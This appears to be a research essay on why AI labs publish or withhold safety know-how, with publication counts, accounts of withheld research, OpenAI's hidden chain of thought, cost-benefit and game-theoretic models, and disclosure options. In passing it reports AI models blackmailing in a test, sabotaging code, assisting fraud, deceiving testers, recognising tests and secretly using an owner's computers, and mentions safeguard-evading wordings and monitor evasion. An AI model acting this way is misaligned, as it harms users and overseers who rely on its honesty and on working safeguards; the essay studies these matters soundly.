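The corrected count came to 80 papers. Of these, 31 were about improving the human feedback that developers use to train models, and 19 were about interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings. Another ten dealt with robustness, meaning how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs, and nine with safety evaluations. That left 11 papers for all the other topics. Anthropic has since published work on several of the thin ones:

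| Topic | Papers from the three labs, January 2022 to July 2024 | Later example from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Making models less capable at dangerous tasks | 2 | A method for confining dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model (December 2025) |
| Models that researchers train to misbehave, for study | 1 | AuditBench (March 2026) |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | A study in which teams of agents were more effective but less aligned than single agents (April 2026) |
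| Controlling models that may have harmful goals | 0 | A method for strengthening the attacks used to test such controls (November 2025) |

Delaney and colleagues warned that research on misbehaving models and interacting systems might progress slowly without outside help, because it would do little for companies' reputation, regulatory compliance or product quality. Their analysis deliberately left out the values of a company's staff and leaders. Anthropic's later papers suggest that those values matter, or that the incentives changed faster than expected, though one company's blog is not evidence of what happened at the other two.

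*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and attributed 383 of them to the companies. It used a much broader definition of safety than Delaney and colleagues did, so its larger total is not comparable with theirs.

The companies wrote mostly about training and testing models before release. Judging by keywords in titles and abstracts, only 4% of their papers on generative AI dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in the whole collection. Companies run filters on their products every day, so they must know a good deal about how those filters fail. OpenAI sought a patent on its content classifier.

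Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. That comparison covers all generative AI research, so it does not show that DeepMind published less about safety.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 2,182 peer-reviewed AI safety papers from across the field, published from 2020 to 2025. Only 28 (1.3%) are about controlling AI systems, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Labs often publish on these subjects in system cards and blog posts, which are not peer-reviewed, so the count understates how much is public. But with so few peer-reviewed papers, outsiders who study the most serious risks depend heavily on what labs choose to post.

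### Accounts of research held back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Management held back some papers for up to six months and blocked others entirely, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. DeepMind responded that it still shared much of its research.

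Much of the research that scientists said DeepMind had held back might help competitors build better products, and is not safety know-how. But they also said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Papers like these could contain evaluation results that other developers need. DeepMind could have warned OpenAI privately about a weakness, but OpenAI's customers and other labs with similar models would not have learned of it.

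Anthropic and OpenAI have been more willing to publish results about each other. In 2025 each company tested the other's models for signs of misalignment, and Anthropic published its findings that August. In July 2026 Anthropic described cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted with fraud.

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later confirmed the general move toward less openness. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, quotes him as saying, about AI research in general, that under commercial pressure some things "can’t be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. Albergotti adds that people at top labs usually tell him secrecy makes no difference, because staff change companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. Even if they are right, this only helps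 companies that hire from one another, and a university or a lab in another country would still have to wait.

Former OpenAI employees have given less specific accounts. Calvin French-Owen, who was an engineer there, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher, speaking anonymously, said that approval to publish had come to require more and more steps, and that it was much harder to publish research that raised a problem without offering a solution. Requiring a solution would hold back early warnings, which are useful to other labs even when nobody yet knows what to do about them. But another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024.

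A senior Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially. Another said in 2025 that researchers were generally very free to publish. Neither claimed that Anthropic published everything. Both were anonymous, and they had some reason to describe the company favorably because they worked there at the time. However, the number of papers and tools on the company's blog is consistent with what they said.

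### OpenAI's hidden reasoning text

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. OpenAI decided not to show it to users and gave them a model-written summary instead.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons for hiding the model's raw chain of thought from users: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring it. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the chain of thought for signs that, for example, the model was manipulating its user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI argued that it should not train the model to make its chain of thought comply with company policies. But without that training, the chain of thought might contain things OpenAI would not want users to see.

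Monitoring is a weaker reason for hiding the model's reasoning than it first looks. It gives OpenAI a reason not to train the model on how its reasoning reads, but OpenAI could leave the text alone and still show it to users. In OpenAI's defence, hiding the text removes a temptation to do that training. A company that displays embarrassing text will come under pressure to clean it up, and training the model to write more politely would be an easy way to do so.

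OpenAI also gave a commercial reason for hiding o1's chain of thought. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison takes this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. Developers call this kind of training distillation. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, explains that a smaller, cheaper model can learn from a stronger model's reasoning, and that OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of using its models this way to make R1.

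The decision also made it harder for outside safety researchers to check OpenAI's models. In April 2025, for example, Anthropic's researchers reported that reasoning models do not always accurately describe their own reasoning, and released their test data for others to use. An outsider who repeats the test on a model that shows only a summary of its reasoning cannot tell whether the model or the summary left something out. A summary might also omit remarks that show a model has recognised a test, like those Apollo Research noticed in Claude 4.6.

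Other developers have chosen differently. DeepSeek released R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who runs it can read everything it writes. In 2025, Wan and colleagues introduced an indicator for whether users can see this kind of text.

OpenAI still uses the chain of thought for safety. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's layers of defence, alongside safety training and behavioural testing. Outsiders see only as much of the chain of thought as OpenAI decides to show them. The 2024 announcement promised a summary only for the o1 series, so OpenAI can show more or less with each new model.

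### Why nobody outside can say how much labs withhold

OpenAI announced that it was hiding the chain of thought and explained why. Outsiders rarely know this much about unpublished research, but much of it probably goes unpublished for innocent reasons. Writing a paper takes time that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and some experiments give weak results or matter only for one product. Delaney and colleagues list the effort of writing a paper as one reason companies might not publish, alongside commercial and national-security concerns. Even when a lab isn't withholding results deliberately, others lose what it learned and may repeat an experiment that has already failed.

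The report about DeepMind is stronger evidence of deliberate withholding than French-Owen's remark about OpenAI. DeepMind's scientists had already written their papers, so the effort of writing cannot explain why management held them back. French-Owen's remark would be true whether OpenAI was hoarding its research or its researchers were too busy to write it up.

Quick, informal ways to publish make it easier to tell whether a lab is withholding a finding deliberately or lacks the time to write it up. Anthropic set up its blog partly for early findings that its researchers did not think worth a full paper. If a lab has an outlet like this and still refuses to let a researcher post a two-page note, lack of time is not a convincing excuse.

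Publication counts don't measure what share of its safety research a lab leaves unpublished, because they leave out how much research it has done. If two labs each publish 20 safety studies in a year, but one completed 25 and the other completed 100, the first left 20% of its work unpublished and the second 80%. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because a lab that publishes less than it did last year may have become more secretive or may have moved its researchers to other work. Strauss and colleagues think both may have happened at DeepMind, which went from being a pure research lab to building Google's Gemini models.

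Counts by topic can mislead too. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, while attackers could use some robustness research to defeat a safeguard. If labs hold back more of their robustness work for that reason, interpretability makes up less of their research than its 24% share of papers suggests. Labs may also have studied topics on which they published nothing.

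A count also gives every finding equal weight. A lab could publish 19 findings out of 20 and keep back the one that would have prevented an accident at another company. Estimating how much safety know-how labs withhold would require a list of each lab's completed studies, detailed enough to judge their value, and only the labs could supply it.

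## Why would a lab share or withhold a safety technique?

Outsiders can work out when a lab would benefit from withholding a safety technique, although they cannot measure how much safety know-how labs withhold. The benefit depends mainly on how much of its advantage the lab would lose by publishing, and on how much it would suffer if a rival without the technique caused a disaster.

### Reasons to withhold

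A safety technique can win customers. A bank that wants an AI agent to handle its accounts will pay more for one that doesn't leak data or delete files. If only one lab knows how to prevent these failures, publishing the method would let competitors sell an equally reliable agent.

This motive is stronger for everyday faults than for catastrophes. A catastrophe would harm every lab's customers, so a customer gains almost no protection by choosing a more careful lab. A lab should therefore be more willing to share a technique that only prevents catastrophes. But many techniques help prevent both everyday faults and catastrophes. A monitor that stops an agent from secretly using its owner's computers for its own purposes saves the owner money today, and might prevent something much worse once agents are more capable.

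A lab may also withhold a technique because it expects stricter regulation. If a government later required every model to pass a test that only that lab's models could pass, the lab would have the market to itself until its competitors caught up. Withholding is risky, though, because a competitor may find the technique before the test is required, and a lab that has published good safety work for years may have more say in what the government requires.

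A lab that publishes its model's failures risks bad publicity. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude model had resorted to blackmail in a test, and critical news coverage followed. A lab that never ran the test would have had nothing to report. Executives who expect such coverage may prefer to fix the fault quietly, in which case other labs don't learn to look for it.

The effort of publishing usually costs little compared with a commercial lead, but it can be decisive when the finding is minor.

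### Reasons to share

According to Bostrom, openness can help a lab recruit, bring it prestige, and let it compare its in-house research with outside standards. He also notes that copying an idea takes time and effort, so whoever had it first may enjoy a short monopoly even if everyone else is free to use it. A lab may therefore keep some of its advantage after publishing a technique.

Sharing also allows outside scrutiny, which Bostrom tentatively suggests benefits safety research more than capability research. A developer soon finds out if it has overrated its model's abilities, because the model fails at its tasks, but it may not find out that it has overrated the model's safety until there is an accident. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's optimism. They may also put more of their effort into safety, since they have less to gain commercially from better performance.

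He adds that a group with an exceptional commitment to safety could lose focus by letting less careful people join in. But he expects most groups to consider themselves exceptional whether or not they are, which makes the argument a convenient excuse for secrecy.

Finally, a rival's accident can damage trust in the whole industry, as with Boeing and Airbus. It might also lead governments to restrict every lab, and a large enough disaster would harm even a careful lab's staff and property. But these reasons to share may not outweigh the reasons to withhold.

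### A simple model of the decision

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. A lab that considers only its own interests shares a technique if

Δp·L + R > C + K

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δp | Fall in the chance that a rival causes a disaster | 1 percentage point |
| L | The lab's own loss from such a disaster | $500 billion |
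| R | Reputation gained, including its value in recruitment | $1 billion |
| C | Competitive advantage lost | $8 billion |
| K | Cost of publishing | $0.1 billion |

With these values, the lower risk of a disaster is worth 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, to the lab. The gain in reputation brings the total benefit of sharing to $6 billion. But sharing costs the lab $8.1 billion, so it withholds the technique because sharing would leave it $2.1 billion worse off.

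If the disaster would cost society as a whole $10 trillion, sharing is worth $100 billion to society. The lab's commercial loss hardly reduces that, because most of the $8 billion would go to its rivals and their customers. The lab makes the wrong choice for society because it would bear only 5% of the damage. The gap between the lab's loss and society's grows with the size of the disaster, since a company cannot lose more than it has. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make the same point about catastrophic failures in general, and expect companies to give such failures too little weight.

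The lab's decision is fairly close, however. If the other values stayed the same, it would share a technique that reduced the risk by more than 1.42 percentage points, cost it less than $5.9 billion in competitive advantage, or gained it more than $3.1 billion in reputation. A sharing norm therefore only has to make up the remaining $2.1 billion, not the lab's whole loss.

Δp depends on what rivals do with the technique. If they are only 50% likely to adopt it, the expected fall in risk is half a percentage point and the shortfall grows to $4.6 billion. If they were about to discover it anyway, both Δp and C would be small, and the decision would depend on reputation and the cost of publishing.

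R can be negative when a finding is about a failure. Suppose a lab discovers that its model deceives the people testing it, and expects $5 billion of damage from bad publicity if it publishes. That damage would cancel the whole benefit of making rivals safer, so the lab would keep quiet even if publishing didn't reduce its competitive advantage.

A norm can also punish withholding. Let d be the chance that others discover it and S the cost to the lab if they do, for example because researchers refuse to work there or other labs stop sharing with it. The lab then shares if

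Δp·L + R + d·S > C + K

In the example, the expected penalty d·S must exceed $2.1 billion. If the chance of detection is 30%, the penalty itself must exceed $7 billion. At 10%, it must exceed $21 billion, which is a lot to expect from disapproval alone.

Enforcing a patent in court is much easier to detect, because lawsuits are public. With the chance of detection, d, close to 1, a penalty of just over $2.1 billion would be enough. The same amount of disapproval should therefore deter patent lawsuits more effectively than secrecy.

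The inequality leaves out concern for other people, although many who work at labs care whether their products cause harm. Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, also assume for much of their analysis that companies pursue only profit. They call this a kind of worst case, do not find it plausible, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. If a lab's leaders would give up $2.1 billion to make a disaster less likely, no penalty is necessary.

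### Why labs may withhold even when they would all gain by sharing

Askell and colleagues consider what happens to responsible development when every company takes its rivals' behaviour as given. Responsible development includes testing systems thoroughly and delaying or abandoning any that are too dangerous, which takes time and money. If coming first pays much better than coming second, a company can get ahead by cutting its safety work, and its rivals then cut theirs to keep up. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

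This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Drug companies also compete to be first but don't race in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure make unsafe products expensive for the seller. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, its developer may not know either, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

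They use "cooperation" to mean keeping up investment in safety, which a company could do without sharing anything. But sharing can create the same problem. Suppose two labs each have a different safety technique, and the values in the example above apply to both. A lab that receives the other's technique gains $5 billion because it is less likely to cause a disaster itself. Suppose it also gains the $8 billion of competitive advantage that the other lab gives up. The table shows what each lab gains or loses.

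| | Lab B shares | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A shares** | A gains $10.9 billion, B gains $10.9 billion | A loses $2.1 billion, B gains $13 billion |
| **Lab A withholds** | A gains $13 billion, B loses $2.1 billion | Neither gains anything |

Lab A is $2.1 billion better off if it withholds, whether or not Lab B shares, and the same is true for Lab B. If each follows its own interest, both withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained $10.9 billion if both had shared.

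Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more confidence that others will cooperate;
- a larger gain when everyone cooperates;
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone;
- a smaller gain for a company that takes advantage of others' cooperation;
- a larger loss when nobody cooperates.

In the example, Lab A would withhold even if it were certain that Lab B would share, because it would prefer $13 billion to $10.9 billion. Confidence in Lab B matters if Lab B will share only when Lab A does, as can happen when labs deal with each other repeatedly, because Lab A must then choose between $10.9 billion and nothing. An expected penalty of more than $2.1 billion for withholding would also make sharing the better choice for each lab, whatever the other did.

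Labs can also avoid this problem through joint research, since neither has to hand over a finished technique and hope for one in return. Askell and colleagues recommend it for problems whose solutions many companies could use, such as proving mathematically that a system has certain properties, or building datasets for safety research, provided the projects comply with competition law. In 2019 they found little active collaboration of this kind, partly because companies had trouble separating research results and code from their product plans. A modest later example is from 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

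Their account is theoretical, and they acknowledge that its main assumption may be wrong. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but in many markets later companies do better because they can learn from the pioneers. They also treat cooperation as all or nothing and assume that each company understands what the other is doing. This last assumption is especially doubtful for sharing, because a lab can't see what its rival has withheld.

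### Openness about safety and openness about capabilities

Sharing can also change how fast labs develop AI and how much time they have to make it safe. Bostrom thinks these effects depend on what a developer is open about.

If developers publish their algorithms and source code, everyone can build similar systems, and the leaders differ mainly in their computing power and data. This shortens their leads, which Bostrom considers dangerous in the final stages of a race to build very advanced AI. The last part of the safety work might take six months and be impossible to start until the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a year's lead could stop to do it, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken, perhaps by a less careful rival. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one, because only a developer well ahead of its rivals can use the slower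 system without losing its lead.

Sharing safety techniques doesn't shrink leads in this way, unless the techniques also make models more capable. It may make a close race less dangerous, because a developer that can adopt a tested method doesn't have to spend months inventing one.

Bostrom separately considers openness about capabilities, which means telling outsiders what AI systems can do and how soon developers expect further advances. This helps governments and the public prepare, but it might also intensify the race. Some safety know-how falls into this category. A lab that reports that its model can help design a dangerous virus warns other developers to test for the same thing, but also tells them how advanced its model is.

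Bostrom worries that if open development leads developers to build their systems from the same code, a flaw in it may appear in all of them. Safety techniques could have the same problem. If every lab relied on one published monitor, anyone who found a way past it could use that against every lab. This is a reason for labs to share several techniques and keep testing them, but a weak reason for secrecy, since an untested private monitor may have flaws too.

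In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) reaches a different conclusion about capability research. Gan models three labs competing through a period that starts when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would destroy what all of them stood to gain. In the model, the competing labs finish the period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months if they chose a common pace to maximise their joint gain.

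In this model, labs would choose to slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so hurrying would not improve its chance of winning. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's models and make them all more dangerous. A lab deciding how fast to go would therefore have to count the whole increase in danger, instead of the third it counts when research is private.

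Bostrom and Gan differ about capability research mainly because they assume different things about what a lab can gain by hurrying. Bostrom assumes that developers are close together but one of them can still win, while Gan assumes that nobody can get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late and keep some research private, which gives them a reason to race again. Gan also acknowledges that the model leaves out foreign rivals who could use the published findings. Real openness about capabilities is therefore probably closer to what Bostrom fears.

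Gan's result is about capability findings, and Gan says that publishing safety findings would have different effects. So the result also isn't evidence that sharing safety know-how would slow a race.

### Labs may respond to better safety by racing faster

In a calculation more relevant to safety know-how, Gan starts with the three labs spending 50% of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety research, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe. Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept to the same pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But they raise capability research to 61% of their computing power, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement and leaves the risk at 66%.

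The labs speed up because they have less to gain from going slowly. A month's delay gives safety researchers time to make later models less dangerous. If better safety research has already removed much of the danger, an extra month removes less of it, while finishing early is as profitable as before. The table also gives the results for larger improvements.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs kept the same pace | Computing power they choose to spend on capability research | Risk at the pace they choose |
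|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 100% higher | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Better safety research lowers the risk in every row, even after the labs speed up. But when Gan makes safety research 25% less productive, the labs also race as fast as they can, and the risk rises to 89%.

Sharing a safety technique could have a similar effect to making safety research more productive, because each lab would get more safety for the same effort. If rivals responded by racing faster, Δp in the inequality would be smaller than an engineer would estimate by assuming that they kept to the same pace. Suppose faster racing cancelled a quarter of the improvement in the earlier example. The lab would then lose $3.35 billion by sharing, and with a 30% chance of detection the penalty for withholding would have to exceed about $11 billion.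 Sharing would still be worth $75 billion to society, so the racing effect does not justify withholding. It is a reason to expect less from sharing and to consider limits on speed as well.

Gan's model does not test any of this, because its labs do not decide whether to publish safety techniques. Gan raises the productivity of safety research at all three labs. The labs are identical, so none has a safety lead to lose or can catch up by adopting another's method. They also cannot change the 5% they spend on safety, whereas a real lab might spend less on its own safety research if it could rely on its rivals'.

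The model has other limits, most of which Gan states. Each lab chooses one level of capability research and keeps to it, so it cannot react when a rival pulls ahead. Income from customers does not affect its choice. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the real danger. Gan repeats some of the main calculations with a 25% risk. If the risk is below about 12%, the model can't explain why labs would race at the assumed speed.

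Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the figure in the model should be higher because it applies to development at full speed. The exact figures depend heavily on assumptions, so they deserve less attention than the idea that labs may offset part of a safety gain by developing AI faster.

### Why self-driving-car companies keep crash data to themselves

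These models assume what companies want. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues instead interviewed twelve employees of self-driving-car companies who work with records of crashes and near-crashes. They asked how the employees managed and shared this data, what problems and concerns they had met, and how they would ideally like sharing to work.

Sharing the data could make every company's cars safer, because self-driving systems are prone to fail in unusual situations that their training data covered poorly. In an earlier study that Sandhaus and colleagues cite, one measure of how many objects a system detects fell to 12.8% in such conditions. A company that recorded an unusual accident could help others prepare for similar ones. But companies rarely share more than the law requires, and public records often omit details engineers need, such as the car's speed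 at the moment of the crash.

The interviews pointed to two barriers that Sandhaus and colleagues say were previously unknown. First, crash data contains knowledge about the models and infrastructure that a company uses to make its cars safer. Preparing the data takes considerable expertise and work, and sharing it can cause political disputes even inside a company. Second, the employees regarded safety knowledge as private and a source of competitive advantage, rather than as public knowledge for the good of society. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that the lack of a reason to share is a bigger obstacle for companies than the lack of tools.

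These barriers correspond to C and K in the inequality, so the interviews support the view that commercial advantage and the cost of preparation both matter. They also show a weakness in the inequality, which treats a company as a single decision-maker. If teams in the same company are reluctant to share with each other, a chief executive's promise of openness may not be enough, because the people who hold the data must also be willing to release it. A professional norm might influence those people more than a norm aimed at companies.

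Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and employees may overestimate how much their company would lose by sharing. AI labs also have different incentives. Safety is a large part of what a self-driving-car company sells, since few people would ride in a car they thought might crash. AI labs compete more on what their models can do, so they may give up less by sharing a safety technique. A car crash also does most of its commercial damage to the company responsible, whereas an AI disaster could be ruinous for every lab. Both differences suggest labs have more reason to share than car companies do, though perhaps still not enough.

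Sandhaus and colleagues propose ways to make sharing less costly. Companies could recreate dangerous road situations on a shared virtual platform without revealing how their own models handle them. Universities could act as intermediaries, and incentive programmes could help pay for preparing the data. Similarly, an AI lab could publish the situation in which its model misbehaved, but not its training methods or internal records. If this reduced the competitive advantage lost in the earlier example from $8 billion to $5 billion, sharing would cost the lab $5.1 billion and bring it $6 billion, so it would share without the threat of a penalty.

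## When is it right to withhold safety know-how?

An AI lab that describes a weakness in its model may help people exploit it, whereas a self-driving-car company can describe a dangerous junction without helping anybody cause a crash. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so sharing them could speed up the race between labs. A blanket duty to share safety know-how would ignore both risks. These risks sometimes justify withholding know-how, but a lab can also cite them when it simply wants to keep a technique from its competitors.

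### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

For findings that people could misuse, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes comparing how much publication would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the same thing themselves or lack the skill to use it. Those who could apply the finding but not discover it themselves gain the most. Defenders gain more if they did not already know about the problem, if a good fix is possible, and if they can get everyone to adopt it.

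Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

In software security, the test often favours publication. A program's maker can usually fix a flaw completely within weeks and send the patch to users over the internet, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. AI researchers borrowed this reasoning when they argued about OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 model in 2019, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that it applies to AI. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social behaviour, which can be hard to change. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude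 that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so a finding that fails their test might still be worth publishing.

Many safety findings fall between these two examples. Suppose a lab finds a wording that gets requests past the safeguards on several companies' models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter for all its users, though attackers may find a new wording that the filter misses. A company that has released its model for download cannot change the copies people already have. Publishing the finding could therefore help the first company protect its model while helping attackers misuse the second company's.

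Details of a safeguard can also help attackers. Researchers built a model called Grover to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. An attacker with a copy of their detector could throw away every article it caught and publish the rest. The researchers found that the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make the detector freely available.

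The law limits which findings a lab can share. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers may accidentally violate national security laws or weapons treaties by studying whether AI helps people develop weapons, or by publishing the results. They often test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, which leaves more doubt about the real danger.

People can also misuse a safety technique directly. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that the training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They cite a report that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Such misuse is a weak argument for secrecy now, since the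 companies already have the technique. Ball and Hackemann recommend measures such as better auditing and competition between models, rather than a halt to alignment research. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of how people could misuse its results.

### Safety techniques that make models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known safety technique that also made models more useful. People choose between a model's answers, and developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

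Paul Christiano, the first author of a 2017 paper on training AI with human feedback, worked on the method at OpenAI as a step towards aligning much more capable systems. He thought researchers would find it easier to study the harder problems once they had a basic method working. Five years later, OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

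Christiano later defended the work in a post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). He argued that the method had not yet mattered much commercially, because simpler kinds of training worked nearly as well. Commenters disputed this. One credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Another thought people were excited mainly because ChatGPT was free and had a convenient chat window. A third replied that $10 billion would be only 2% to 5% of total AI investment, and guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks.

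These figures are guesses about the release of ChatGPT, not the publication of the method. If OpenAI had kept human feedback secret, it could still have released ChatGPT and caused the same excitement. Secrecy would have slowed only OpenAI's rivals, which might meanwhile have sold models that were worse at doing what people wanted. Outsiders would also have found it harder to study the method's flaws. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* argues that companies should disclose more about how they use human feedback, partly so that others can track whether its known problems are being solved.

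The dispute affects much of what labs publish, since improving human feedback was the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count of safety papers. It would be easier to settle if researchers could measure how much safety and capability overlap. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this for 26 chat models. They combined the results of 12 standard tests into one capability score for each model, then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe.

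| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
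| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 68% with each other, and MT-Bench, which measures roughly what human feedback trains a model to do, correlated just as strongly with the capability score. But more capable models were more sycophantic, so a lab can't expect to fix sycophancy just by making its models more capable.

These correlations compare finished models, so they do not show how much a particular safety technique would improve a model's abilities, which a lab needs to know when deciding whether to publish. They also depend on the choice of measure. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied a test of whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour by AI agents. Across 20 models, the test's usual score correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge. When they counted only how often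 a model correctly recognised harmless behaviour, the correlation was 0.16, although it had been 0.85 for the first nine models. A lab that wanted to withhold a safety finding on the grounds that it was too close to capability research might well find a measure to support that claim.

A lab could get better evidence by testing the same model with and without the technique. It could then answer two questions from the checklist in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022): how the work improves safety more than general capability, and how it might still speed up capability gains.

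### Sharing part of a finding, or sharing it with fewer people

A lab that can't safely publish everything has other options besides silence.

| Option | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Defenders would gain more than attackers | The lab cannot take it back |
| Delayed publication | Defenders need time to prepare a fix | The lab may keep extending the delay |
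| Sharing among vetted labs | Several labs have the same weakness | Small developers and outside researchers are left out |
| Sharing with a government institute | Judging the danger requires secret information | Other labs benefit only if the institute warns them |
| Publishing the finding without the recipe | Others can protect themselves once they know about the problem | Outsiders cannot easily check the result |

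*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reviews how other fields use such options. In computer security, the person who finds a flaw commonly tells those who can fix it, and the public learns of it after the fix. The delay is often only about a month. A weakness in an AI model may never have a complete fix, so a lab that waits for one might never publish. The lab would do better to set a publication date at the start and justify any extension.

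Wasil and colleagues also suggest that a lab could record a finding in a private, date-stamped archive and publish it once another team had published something similar, or after a fixed period. The date stamp would let the researchers claim some of the credit. The proposal is mainly for findings that make models more capable, and Wasil and colleagues admit that it could slow the release of safety information. Waiting for another team is a poor rule for safety know-how, because that team has to repeat the work before anyone else can benefit.

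Biologists have published findings while withholding dangerous details. After discovering a new form of a highly lethal nerve toxin, researchers left its genetic sequence out of their first paper but gave it to colleagues who could help develop an antitoxin. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended removing details from a paper on how to make a deadly bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year while officials reviewed the safety rules, and the journal *Science* eventually published the paper. The board had no power to enforce its recommendation, so the delay in publication was largely the result of a norm.

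From 1946, American nuclear law treated information about nuclear production as secret from the moment somebody created it, even if no official had classified it. That would be a bad default for AI safety know-how, most of which is far less dangerous than a bomb design and useful to many more people.

Labs already exchange some findings privately, and they could also give the more dangerous ones to a government institute. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general insights widely and sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. They also warned that companies have strong reasons to suppress information if disclosing it could make them liable.

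### Would the lab still withhold it if no competitor could profit?

Labs often have both commercial and safety reasons for withholding information, as OpenAI did when it hid o1's reasoning text. In 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Readers can't tell from this which details OpenAI would have published without competitors.

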